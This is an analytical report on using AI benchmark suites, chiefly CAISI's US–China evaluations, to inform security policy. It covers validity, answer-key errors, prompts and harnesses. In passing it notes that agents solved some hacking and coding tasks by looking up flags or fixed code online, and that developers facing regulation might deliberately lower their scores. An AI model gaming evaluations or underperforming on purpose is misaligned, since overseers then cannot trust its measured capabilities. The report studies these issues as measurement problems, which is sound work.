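# Benchmarks for Tracking National Progress in Machine Learning: Their Use in Global Security Policy

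## What is measured and why governments want it

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the US Commerce Department, published an estimate of how far China trails the United States in artificial intelligence. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then, and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Several governments and research groups now run standard tests on AI models from different countries and combine the scores, and officials cite the results when they argue over policy towards rival countries.

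The basic tool for comparing AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark in CAISI's report has 285 difficult hacking challenges, and a model's score is the share it solves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the set. On GPQA-Diamond, a collection of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. The science scores alone would suggest that the two countries are nearly level, so evaluators use a benchmark suite, a group of benchmarks chosen to cover a range of abilities. CAISI's suite had nine benchmarks in five fields.

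A frontier model is one more capable than any released before it, either in the world or in one country, and the distinction matters. According to CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at the Chinese frontier but well behind the world's. Frontier status doesn't last. AP's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it ranked ninth, because American developers had released newer models.

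DeepSeek V4 Pro is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it. CAISI ran its own copy on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. With a closed model, testers depend on the developer's online service or consent. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI therefore depends on Chinese companies' willingness to release the weights of their best models.

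A model is usually credited to the country where its developer has its headquarters. This convention is workable, but it ignores where the model's capabilities came from. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that Cursor, an American coding product, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, yet by headquarters the result counts as American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. China denies the charge. If the committee is right, the lag in months between American and Chinese models partly measures how fast Chinese laboratories can copy American capabilities, and is a weaker measure of how well they would do without models to copy.

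### Four reasons to measure

A government may want to use benchmarks to avoid surprise, assess a rival, trigger a rule when some capability appears, or give negotiators facts that both sides accept. A test that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

To avoid surprise, governments need to learn of a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. The tasks have to be harder than today's models can manage, and testers have to draw out each model's best performance and get access early, preferably before release. A false alarm does far less harm than a missed warning. It hardly matters whose model shows the capability first. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration reasoned that because America leads, the dangers in its own best models are probably a "preview" of what hostile states will soon have. By that reasoning, the government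 can learn what China will have next year by testing what American companies have now. The reasoning fails if America has lost its lead, and no outsider can be certain that it hasn't, because tests of released models would miss any that China keeps private. In an interview for Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "quite possible" that China has very good private systems.

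To assess a rival, a government must compare both countries' models on the same tasks under the same conditions, and the tasks must be varied enough that one side's speciality does not decide the outcome. Absolute scores matter less, since a suite that is somewhat too hard for every model can still rank them correctly. Anything that favours one side, such as test questions that one developer's model has already seen in training, distorts the comparison. Even informed people disagree widely about the size of the US lead over China. Around the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios cited both David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who put the lead at six to nine months, and Stanford's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it.

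A rule that takes effect when a model can do a particular thing needs an absolute threshold, regardless of how the model ranks against others. The American example is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a legal category that could include several models at once. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the scheme is voluntary in form but includes a government-managed review window before release.

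Using a benchmark score to trigger government action also reverses the developer's incentive. A company racing foreign competitors wants a high score, but one whose product the government might delay has reason to prefer a low score. A test that prevents companies from inflating their scores may do nothing to stop them from deliberately lowering them.

Negotiators need a figure that the other side believes, so the other government must be able to repeat the test or at least inspect how the testers ran it. A classified American benchmark cannot provide such a figure, and a public one probably cannot either if its sponsor announces the outcome as a victory. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick near the top as saying that "American AI dominates,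 with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The measurements may have been sound, but a Chinese official would have no reason to accept them without checking. Governments still need figures that both sides believe. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint implies international verification and mutual assurance. Openness also has a drawback, because once the tasks are public, developers can train on them.

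These aims have already conflicted in Washington. Days after the June order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Senator Ted Budd objected, saying CAISI had played a leading role in publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, and asked the White House to let it keep publishing where possible. Secrecy makes sense for a trigger because it keeps the tasks away from developers, but applying it to the whole agency also cut off the public comparison of the two countries.

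### The proposal of 2021

The case for governments doing this work themselves predates all of these offices. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wrote that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by convening experts from time to time. This was slow, and new products kept surprising them. Their examples were facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake video), which had spent many years in open research before they reached the public. Any government that tracked the published results could have anticipated both.

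Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring repeats the measurement over time to show changes. An estimate like CAISI's depends on monitoring, because showing that a Chinese model matches the American models of eight months ago requires a record of what American models could do then.

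They wanted governments to monitor two things. The first was the behaviour of systems already in use, especially their potential for harm. They cited a 2019 study in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The second was the growth of new capabilities, which governments could track through benchmark results, counts of research papers, and closer study of fields that bear on security, such as software that attacks or defends other software without human help. The uses they listed included checking compliance with regulation, giving early warning, and comparing countries' strengths. They mentioned shared facts for diplomacy only in passing, as an aid to "international coordination".

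They predicted that without such a programme, the knowledge gap between companies and governments would widen, lawmakers would react to surprises with hurried and imprecise laws, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

Much of what the 2021 paper recommended now exists, though in a different form. The paper envisaged governments testing systems any customer could buy, and it expressly disclaimed privileged access to companies' secrets. CAISI went much further. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to the center's announcement as reported in Gökkoyun (2026), *Google, Microsoft ve xAI, ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. The announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,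 and the White House then had CAISI take it down. The subject matter has also shifted. The 2021 paper discusses bias and fairness at length, whereas CAISI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities concentrate on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons.

On one point events have gone against the proposal. Whittlestone and Clark worried that country comparisons from think tanks and companies might not last, and expected a mandated government function to be steadier. The American one has been anything but. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick gave it a new name and new tasks in June 2025, as the House Science Committee (2026) recounts. In April 2026 it acquired a director and lost him within days. His successor left after a few months, and by November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the office had no permanent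 head, had stopped publishing its research, and bore yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (CAISI remains the more familiar name, and the one under which it published the evaluations discussed here.)

### Who measures now, and on whose instructions

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, explicitly told CAISI to compare countries by leading assessments of the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. A month later, the Action Plan repeated the task almost word for word and tied it to a search for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models. Another passage, which Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes, has CAISI test Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist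 Party talking points. The Commerce statement also charges the center with defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so the office that measures the gap between countries also advocates for one of them. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want measurements from other sources. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

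Other agencies are largely responsible for tracking unreleased Chinese AI work. The Action Plan recommends that several of them monitor foreign frontier AI projects that bear on national security, a recommendation that researchers at the think tank IAPS singled out.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding mission, which did not include ranking nations, was to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the country, so it serves the early-warning purpose. It tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards.

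China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, helps write industry standards and tests large models against its own benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs a public evaluation platform called OpenCompass. The laboratory also develops models, so it ranks a field in which it competes.

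The independent groups do not report to any government. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects benchmark results from many sources and combines them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report that compares countries on many indicators; Clark co-wrote the 2021 edition. Artificial Analysis maintains a continuously updated ranking. Data from these groups can help check government findings. In May 2026, for example, CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, but Artificial Analysis's data, which The Decoder compared with it, showed a roughly constant gap.

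### Inputs and outputs

All the scores so far measure what a finished model can do. A government can also track what goes into making one, mainly chips, money, data and researchers. Whittlestone and Clark recommended measuring both, and thought that inputs might sometimes give earlier warning, since a company has to assemble its computing power before it has a model to test.

Inputs and benchmark scores can support opposite conclusions about the same country. People who doubt that China has caught up tend to cite inputs. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. Others cite benchmark scores to argue that China has nearly closed the gap. Both could be right, because scores measure the models China has released, while its chip supply is a better indicator of what it can build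 next and how many users it can serve.

Converting between computing power and capability is difficult because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. By the estimates Barnett cites, an amount of computing power just sufficient for a dangerous ability today would be between 3 and 60 times what is needed in a year. Distillation weakens the link further, since a developer who trains on a rival's outputs gets some benefit from inputs that the rival paid for.

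A large advantage of inputs for anyone drafting an agreement is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The regime Barnett analyses therefore limits the computation used in training, with the chips kept in monitored data centres, rather than relying on test scores. A benchmark can reveal a capability only once the model exists, and Barnett argues that by then it may be too late, because a state that says it has deleted a model has no good way to prove that no copy survives.

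## How a benchmark suite is designed and validated

CAISI's estimate of eight months depends heavily on which tasks it gave the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but it solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges. CAISI had to decide how much of each to include. Designers make most such choices before anyone runs a model.

### From an ability to a set of tasks

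Designers begin by naming the ability they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the ability from the task used to measure it and the rule for scoring that task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. A model could get the same score by reasoning carefully or by having seen very similar problems in training.

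Benchmarks that compare countries try to measure something as broad as "AI capability", so designers split it into domains and look for tasks in each. In May 2026 CAISI used the domains of cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This list is weighted towards work that is easy to mark and omits persuasion and military planning, though a defence ministry might care more about either than about competition mathematics.

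The table lists the nine benchmarks with two models' scores. Some of the task descriptions come from CAISI's July report on a Beijing company's model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes CAISI's tests more fully.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges (285) | 71% | 32% (estimated) |
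| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewrite a working program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real code libraries (489) | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Give short answers to science olympiad problems | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 96% | 90% |
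| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve school competition problems (30) | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve school competition problems (55) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve school competition problems (58) | 99% | 96% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond comes from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to recover a secret string of text called the flag. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) explains that these contests typically last 24 to 48 hours and that their servers are short-lived, so students who want to retry an old challenge have to rebuild it by hand. Arizona State University keeps past challenges in working order, and CAISI took its test from the university's platform. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024)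 emphasises that flags also make marking easy, because a program can compare two strings and nobody has to judge the quality of the hacking.

CAISI wrote PortBench itself. The model receives a working command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) and must rewrite it in a different programming language without changing its behavior. CAISI then runs the new version against test cases the model has never seen and reports the highest percentage it passed. Partial solutions therefore earn credit on PortBench, unlike on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

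GPQA-Diamond's questions are multiple-choice, so a model can get some right by guessing. On FrontierScience, a second AI model marks the answers, so any marking mistakes affect the score.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even an exact scoring rule fails if the answer key is wrong, as Epoch AI discovered with FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that is not in CAISI's suite. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours, and some would take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer.

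Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for Epoch AI, and second reviews of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 needed correction, a rate Epoch considered comparable to other major benchmarks. When Epoch published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, its staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human reviewers checked the set, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

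The earlier estimates are perhaps more worrying than the errors. Epoch checked a sample, published the result, and invited people to report mistakes, but its estimate was still wrong by a factor of about eight. The problems are so hard that few people can tell whether an answer key is right, and almost all of them are private, so outsiders had little chance to notice the errors.

Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that a third of the keys are wrong, that the errors fall evenly across easy and hard problems, and that no model ever matches a wrong key. A model able to solve 90% of the problems would score 60%, and one able to solve 60% would score 40%. The ranking would still be correct, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20, making the country that is behind look closer to the leader than it is.

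### Difficulty, secrecy and a human yardstick

Tasks that every model solves, or that none can, add nothing to a comparison. CAISI's mathematics tests add almost nothing. On OTIS-AIME-2025, which has 30 questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by about one question. The two models are 33 to 39 points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but at most 7 points apart on the other six tests, so three of the nine tests account for nearly all the measured gap between the countries.

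A suite of only hard tasks would also be inadequate, because older and weaker models would all score near zero and CAISI could not trace progress over time. Its May chart of the two countries therefore used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. In its July report, CAISI named some of the older tests it still uses for such charts, including Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

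The designers must also decide what to keep secret. A held-out test uses tasks that developers never see, so their models cannot have trained on them. CAISI counts two of its nine benchmarks as held out, PortBench and the semi-private portion of ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. A few third parties may have seen the semi-private tasks. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and pwn.college's collection of past challenges, *CTF Archive*, is open source. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since started a separate programme that relies on blind data. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

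Some developers have access to benchmark questions that are kept secret from others. Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. That may have done no harm, but no Chinese developer has the same access, and anyone using FrontierMath to compare the United States and China would have to account for this difference.

The last component is a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench puts it behind GPT-5.5, but doesn't show whether a professional programmer would score 30% or 95%. GPQA-Diamond builds in a human comparison by including only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. CAISI's May results include no human scores. Such scores matter little for ranking countries, but a regulator setting a legal threshold would want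 them to help judge whether a model can replace a skilled attacker.

### Checks on validity, and how they fail

Once a suite exists, its makers can check whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Psychologists developed most of these checks for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Content validity requires the tasks to represent all the important parts of the ability being measured. CAISI's science domain falls short of this. FrontierScience contains both olympiad problems and open-ended problems that resemble pieces of real research, but CAISI ran only the olympiad part, according to its July report. The other science test is multiple-choice. The domain that CAISI called "natural sciences" in May therefore consists entirely of exam questions, and a model that could plan an experiment would get no credit for it. CAISI's July name for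 the domain, "science and knowledge", fits somewhat better.

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures, can fail even when coverage is good. CAISI reviewed records of its own evaluations and found that agents (models working through a task with tools) had solved some Cybench challenges by finding the flags or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install the software they needed. The tasks in that benchmark are real software bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent could look up the corrected code. When an agent found an answer online, its score reflected its ability to search instead of the hacking or programming ability that CAISI meant to measure.

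One way to catch such failures is to compare tests with each other. Scores should rise and fall together on two tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and be less closely related on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). CAISI's two software tests don't agree very well. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is secret. PortBench may require a skill that fixing individual faults does not, or public tasks may have leaked into training data and raised the scores on SWE-Bench Verified. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and the answer affects estimates of the American lead in programming.

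A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict how a model will perform outside the test. Bean and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. One of CAISI's three mathematics tests draws on a mock version of that contest. GSM8K has a similar weakness, as models scored significantly lower when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind.

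A benchmark meant to predict how a model will perform in military use has to test the people using it as well as the model. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a Pentagon research programme on autonomous air combat in which test pilots could override the software. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of the software alone would have overestimated how well the pilot and software would fight together.

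The most basic requirement is reliability. A model should get about the same score each time, and changes unrelated to the ability being tested should not affect the score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its explanation and answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, a difference larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on those tests.

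Chance also affects scores. In its July results, CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8% (±5.4) on PortBench and GLM-5.2 41.7% (±4.5). These two Chinese models are too close to rank, but each differs from GPT-5.5 by at least 34 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark makers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to find 2,189 that might introduce a benchmark for language models. An AI model screened out most of the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's definition of the ability being tested, source of tasks, scoring method, and claims based on the results.

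Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the tasks came from readily available data in 12.3% of benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Exact matching against an answer key was the most common scoring rule, used at least in part by 81.3%. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and 32.4% compared models with people.

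Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, which is the most troubling figure for anyone reading national comparisons. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a three-point gap is due to chance.

These percentages have limitations. Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is moderate agreement, and the method is less precise than the decimals suggest. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. It relies on what authors reported, so a sound test with a careless write-up would appear flawed.

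CAISI does better than most by these standards. It publishes margins of error and uses two held-out tests, but it is weaker on definitions. In May, it described ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of abstract reasoning without defining abstract reasoning.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft's three parts: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI concedes that automated tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and recommends them mainly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI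 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers responded with their own findings on how reliably AI agents behave.

A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. The questions in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have written, and policymakers usually care about accuracy on the larger set. NIST applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, to estimate that accuracy and to show how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In many cases the method gave more precise error estimates than current techniques.

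In August NIST released a draft, AI 200-2, that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't help compare countries, which requires everyone to use the same test.

Governments have begun to agree on shared practices, but not yet on how to design tests. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July that does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or how to interpret the results. It also leaves the special problems of testing agents, as PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond do, to other documents. NIST lists among its open questions which methods of creating and grading benchmarks are valid and reliable.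 None of these documents provides an agreed international standard for a suite like CAISI's.

### Who should set the exam

Companies and universities write most benchmarks, and some American policy thinkers want the government to commission more of them. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang's essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that companies prefer tests that help them sell products, while academics prefer specialised tests that lead to papers. Neither group has much reason to write a test about the resilience of the power grid or the risk that an AI adviser escalates a crisis. The civil service also has expertise on such problems that a small team of researchers would lack.

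A proposed office called TELOS, perhaps within NIST, would pay outside experts to build tests and then host public leaderboards. A one-year pilot would cost $50 million, five times CAISI's annual budget. Each of five evaluations would cost $5 million, and the rest would go to staff, workshops and outside advice.

The argument depends on the claim that a popular test draws research towards what it measures. Krier and Wang cite FrontierMath, on which no model scored above 2% at its launch in 2024 and the best reached 25% a few months later. But models were improving at nearly everything in those months, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the test caused. If Krier and Wang are right, though, publishing a test to steer companies towards some ability will soon produce models that are unusually good at that test. A government that does this will find the score a worse guide to the models'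 general abilities.

The FAS memo on defense procurement says that the Defense Department has no standard safety benchmarks and relies on vendor-led pilot programs. It argues that the department should write its own tests, keep them in a central repository, and apply them both before awarding a contract and after the product is in use. The tests would cover abilities such as identifying objects correctly in satellite images or resisting deliberately corrupted data. This part of the case for government benchmarks seems strong, because a military buyer knows its missions and has classified knowledge of the threats, while a vendor testing its own product has an incentive to grade it leniently.

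A buyer can test models however it likes because it only has to satisfy itself, but a government ranking a rival's models also has to convince others. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows little sign that the center wrote tasks to make Chinese models fail, though it is natural to suspect this, and The Decoder remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI assembled or wrote two of the three tests on which the Chinese model did worst, but it also assembled all three mathematics tests, on which the two countries' models score almost equally. The gap on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles is also about as wide as the gap on CAISI's own PortBench.

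CAISI has more discretion in choosing domains. It states that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results, which rules out the crudest form of cherry-picking, running many benchmarks and publishing only the favorable results. However, it gives no date or document for the commitment. It had also tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, so it had some idea of where they were weak. The suite also changed quickly. The July results have no abstract reasoning domain and include a new cyber test, ExploitBench. There may be good technical reasons for both changes, but the two reports don't describe performance on the same set of tests.

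Publishing the list of domains and tests before each evaluation would take CAISI little effort and would let outsiders check the commitment, but it would not make the evaluation neutral. CAISI helped shape the preliminary consensus on testing among the international network's members, and CAISI (2026) promised in the same announcement to "advocate for U.S. interests" in that forum. A Chinese official who doubted that PortBench was fair still could not inspect its tasks.

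## How the tests are run so that scores can be compared

Even if a Chinese official could inspect PortBench and approved of every task, the scores would still be open to dispute, because one model can score very differently on the same tasks. The tester decides where the model runs, what instructions it gets, what software surrounds it, how long it may work and how many tries it has. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two countries' models.

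A tester can give every model the same conditions or give each model the conditions that suit it best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always marking answers the same way, but lets the prompt and settings depend on the test's purpose, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. A government assessing a rival wants to see each model at its best, but the other side can object to any adjustment made for one model.

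### Where the model runs

CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, but ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers with weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Testing a model from downloaded weights has two advantages. The tester can keep the file and run the identical model again next year, whereas a company can change its online service at any time. The test questions also stay with the tester. ARC Prize calls one of its question sets "semi-private" because it has to send the questions to companies' servers. It makes the companies agree not to keep them but still expects some leakage. CAISI's PortBench tasks passed through outside servers when it tested American models but not when it tested Chinese ones.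 If anyone kept copies, the benefit would go to future American models.

The drawback is that the tester may set the model up badly, through a bug in the software that runs it or a mistake in the template that formats its input. In CAISI's comparison, such a fault would lower only the Chinese models' scores.

Numerical precision is another risk. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs but rounds the numbers more coarsely. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users.

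To rule out setup errors, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's scores, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, and got matching results. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced only GPQA-Diamond. The check is sensible but coarse. CAISI's standard error for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond is 2 points, so a fault that lowered the model's score by two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Both tests also consist of exam questions with short answers, so they wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only after many steps of work with tools. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which produced two of the three largest gaps between the countries, both involve such work.

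### The prompt

The Z.ai prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores may help the model reason, or it may simply help the marking software find the answer.

CAISI doesn't say whether it gave other models the same prompt as GLM-5.2. It probably didn't, because its July mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those it published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. Giving GLM-5.2 its own prompt would be some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI runs Chinese models carelessly, but it would also mean that the models were not all tested with the same instructions.

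If a tester tries twenty prompts on the test questions and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. The network advises testers to adjust prompts on one part of the test, typically 70–80% of the questions, and report the score on the rest. On a 30-question test such as OTIS-AIME-2025, that would leave six to nine questions for the final score.

### The harness

For most tasks that involve tools, CAISI used the ReAct agent built into Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. In this harness, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The harness is generic, and developers often train their models for more elaborate ones. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks the likely causes are its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), harness and token budget.

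The clearest case of a harness effect involves two American results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model on the same day and the same private games.

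The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score came from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which turns on memory features that OpenAI designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before acting.

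| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this hardly affects the comparison. Astra scored far higher in the adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the adapter run cost less.

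OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra leave little doubt that the effect is real.

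ARC Prize had good reason to start with a bare harness, because a hand-crafted one can contain its builders' solution to the problem. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, in testing with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one when using a hand-crafted harness. OpenAI's memory features contain nothing about any particular game, so the 99.9% seems a fair measure of what Astra can do in OpenAI's own software. The 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' Standard results.

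Many people compared scores from two different harnesses. OpenAI advertised Astra's 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that score spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. When both models are run on the Standard harness, the gap between them is 55 points instead of 92. If one of the models had been Chinese, the mistake would have overstated a national lead by 37 points.

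CAISI avoided this fault with the Chinese models by following their developers' settings for preserving internal reasoning. It is unclear whether CAISI's generic agent lowers the scores of American or Chinese models more, but CAISI could answer this by publishing scores from a second harness.

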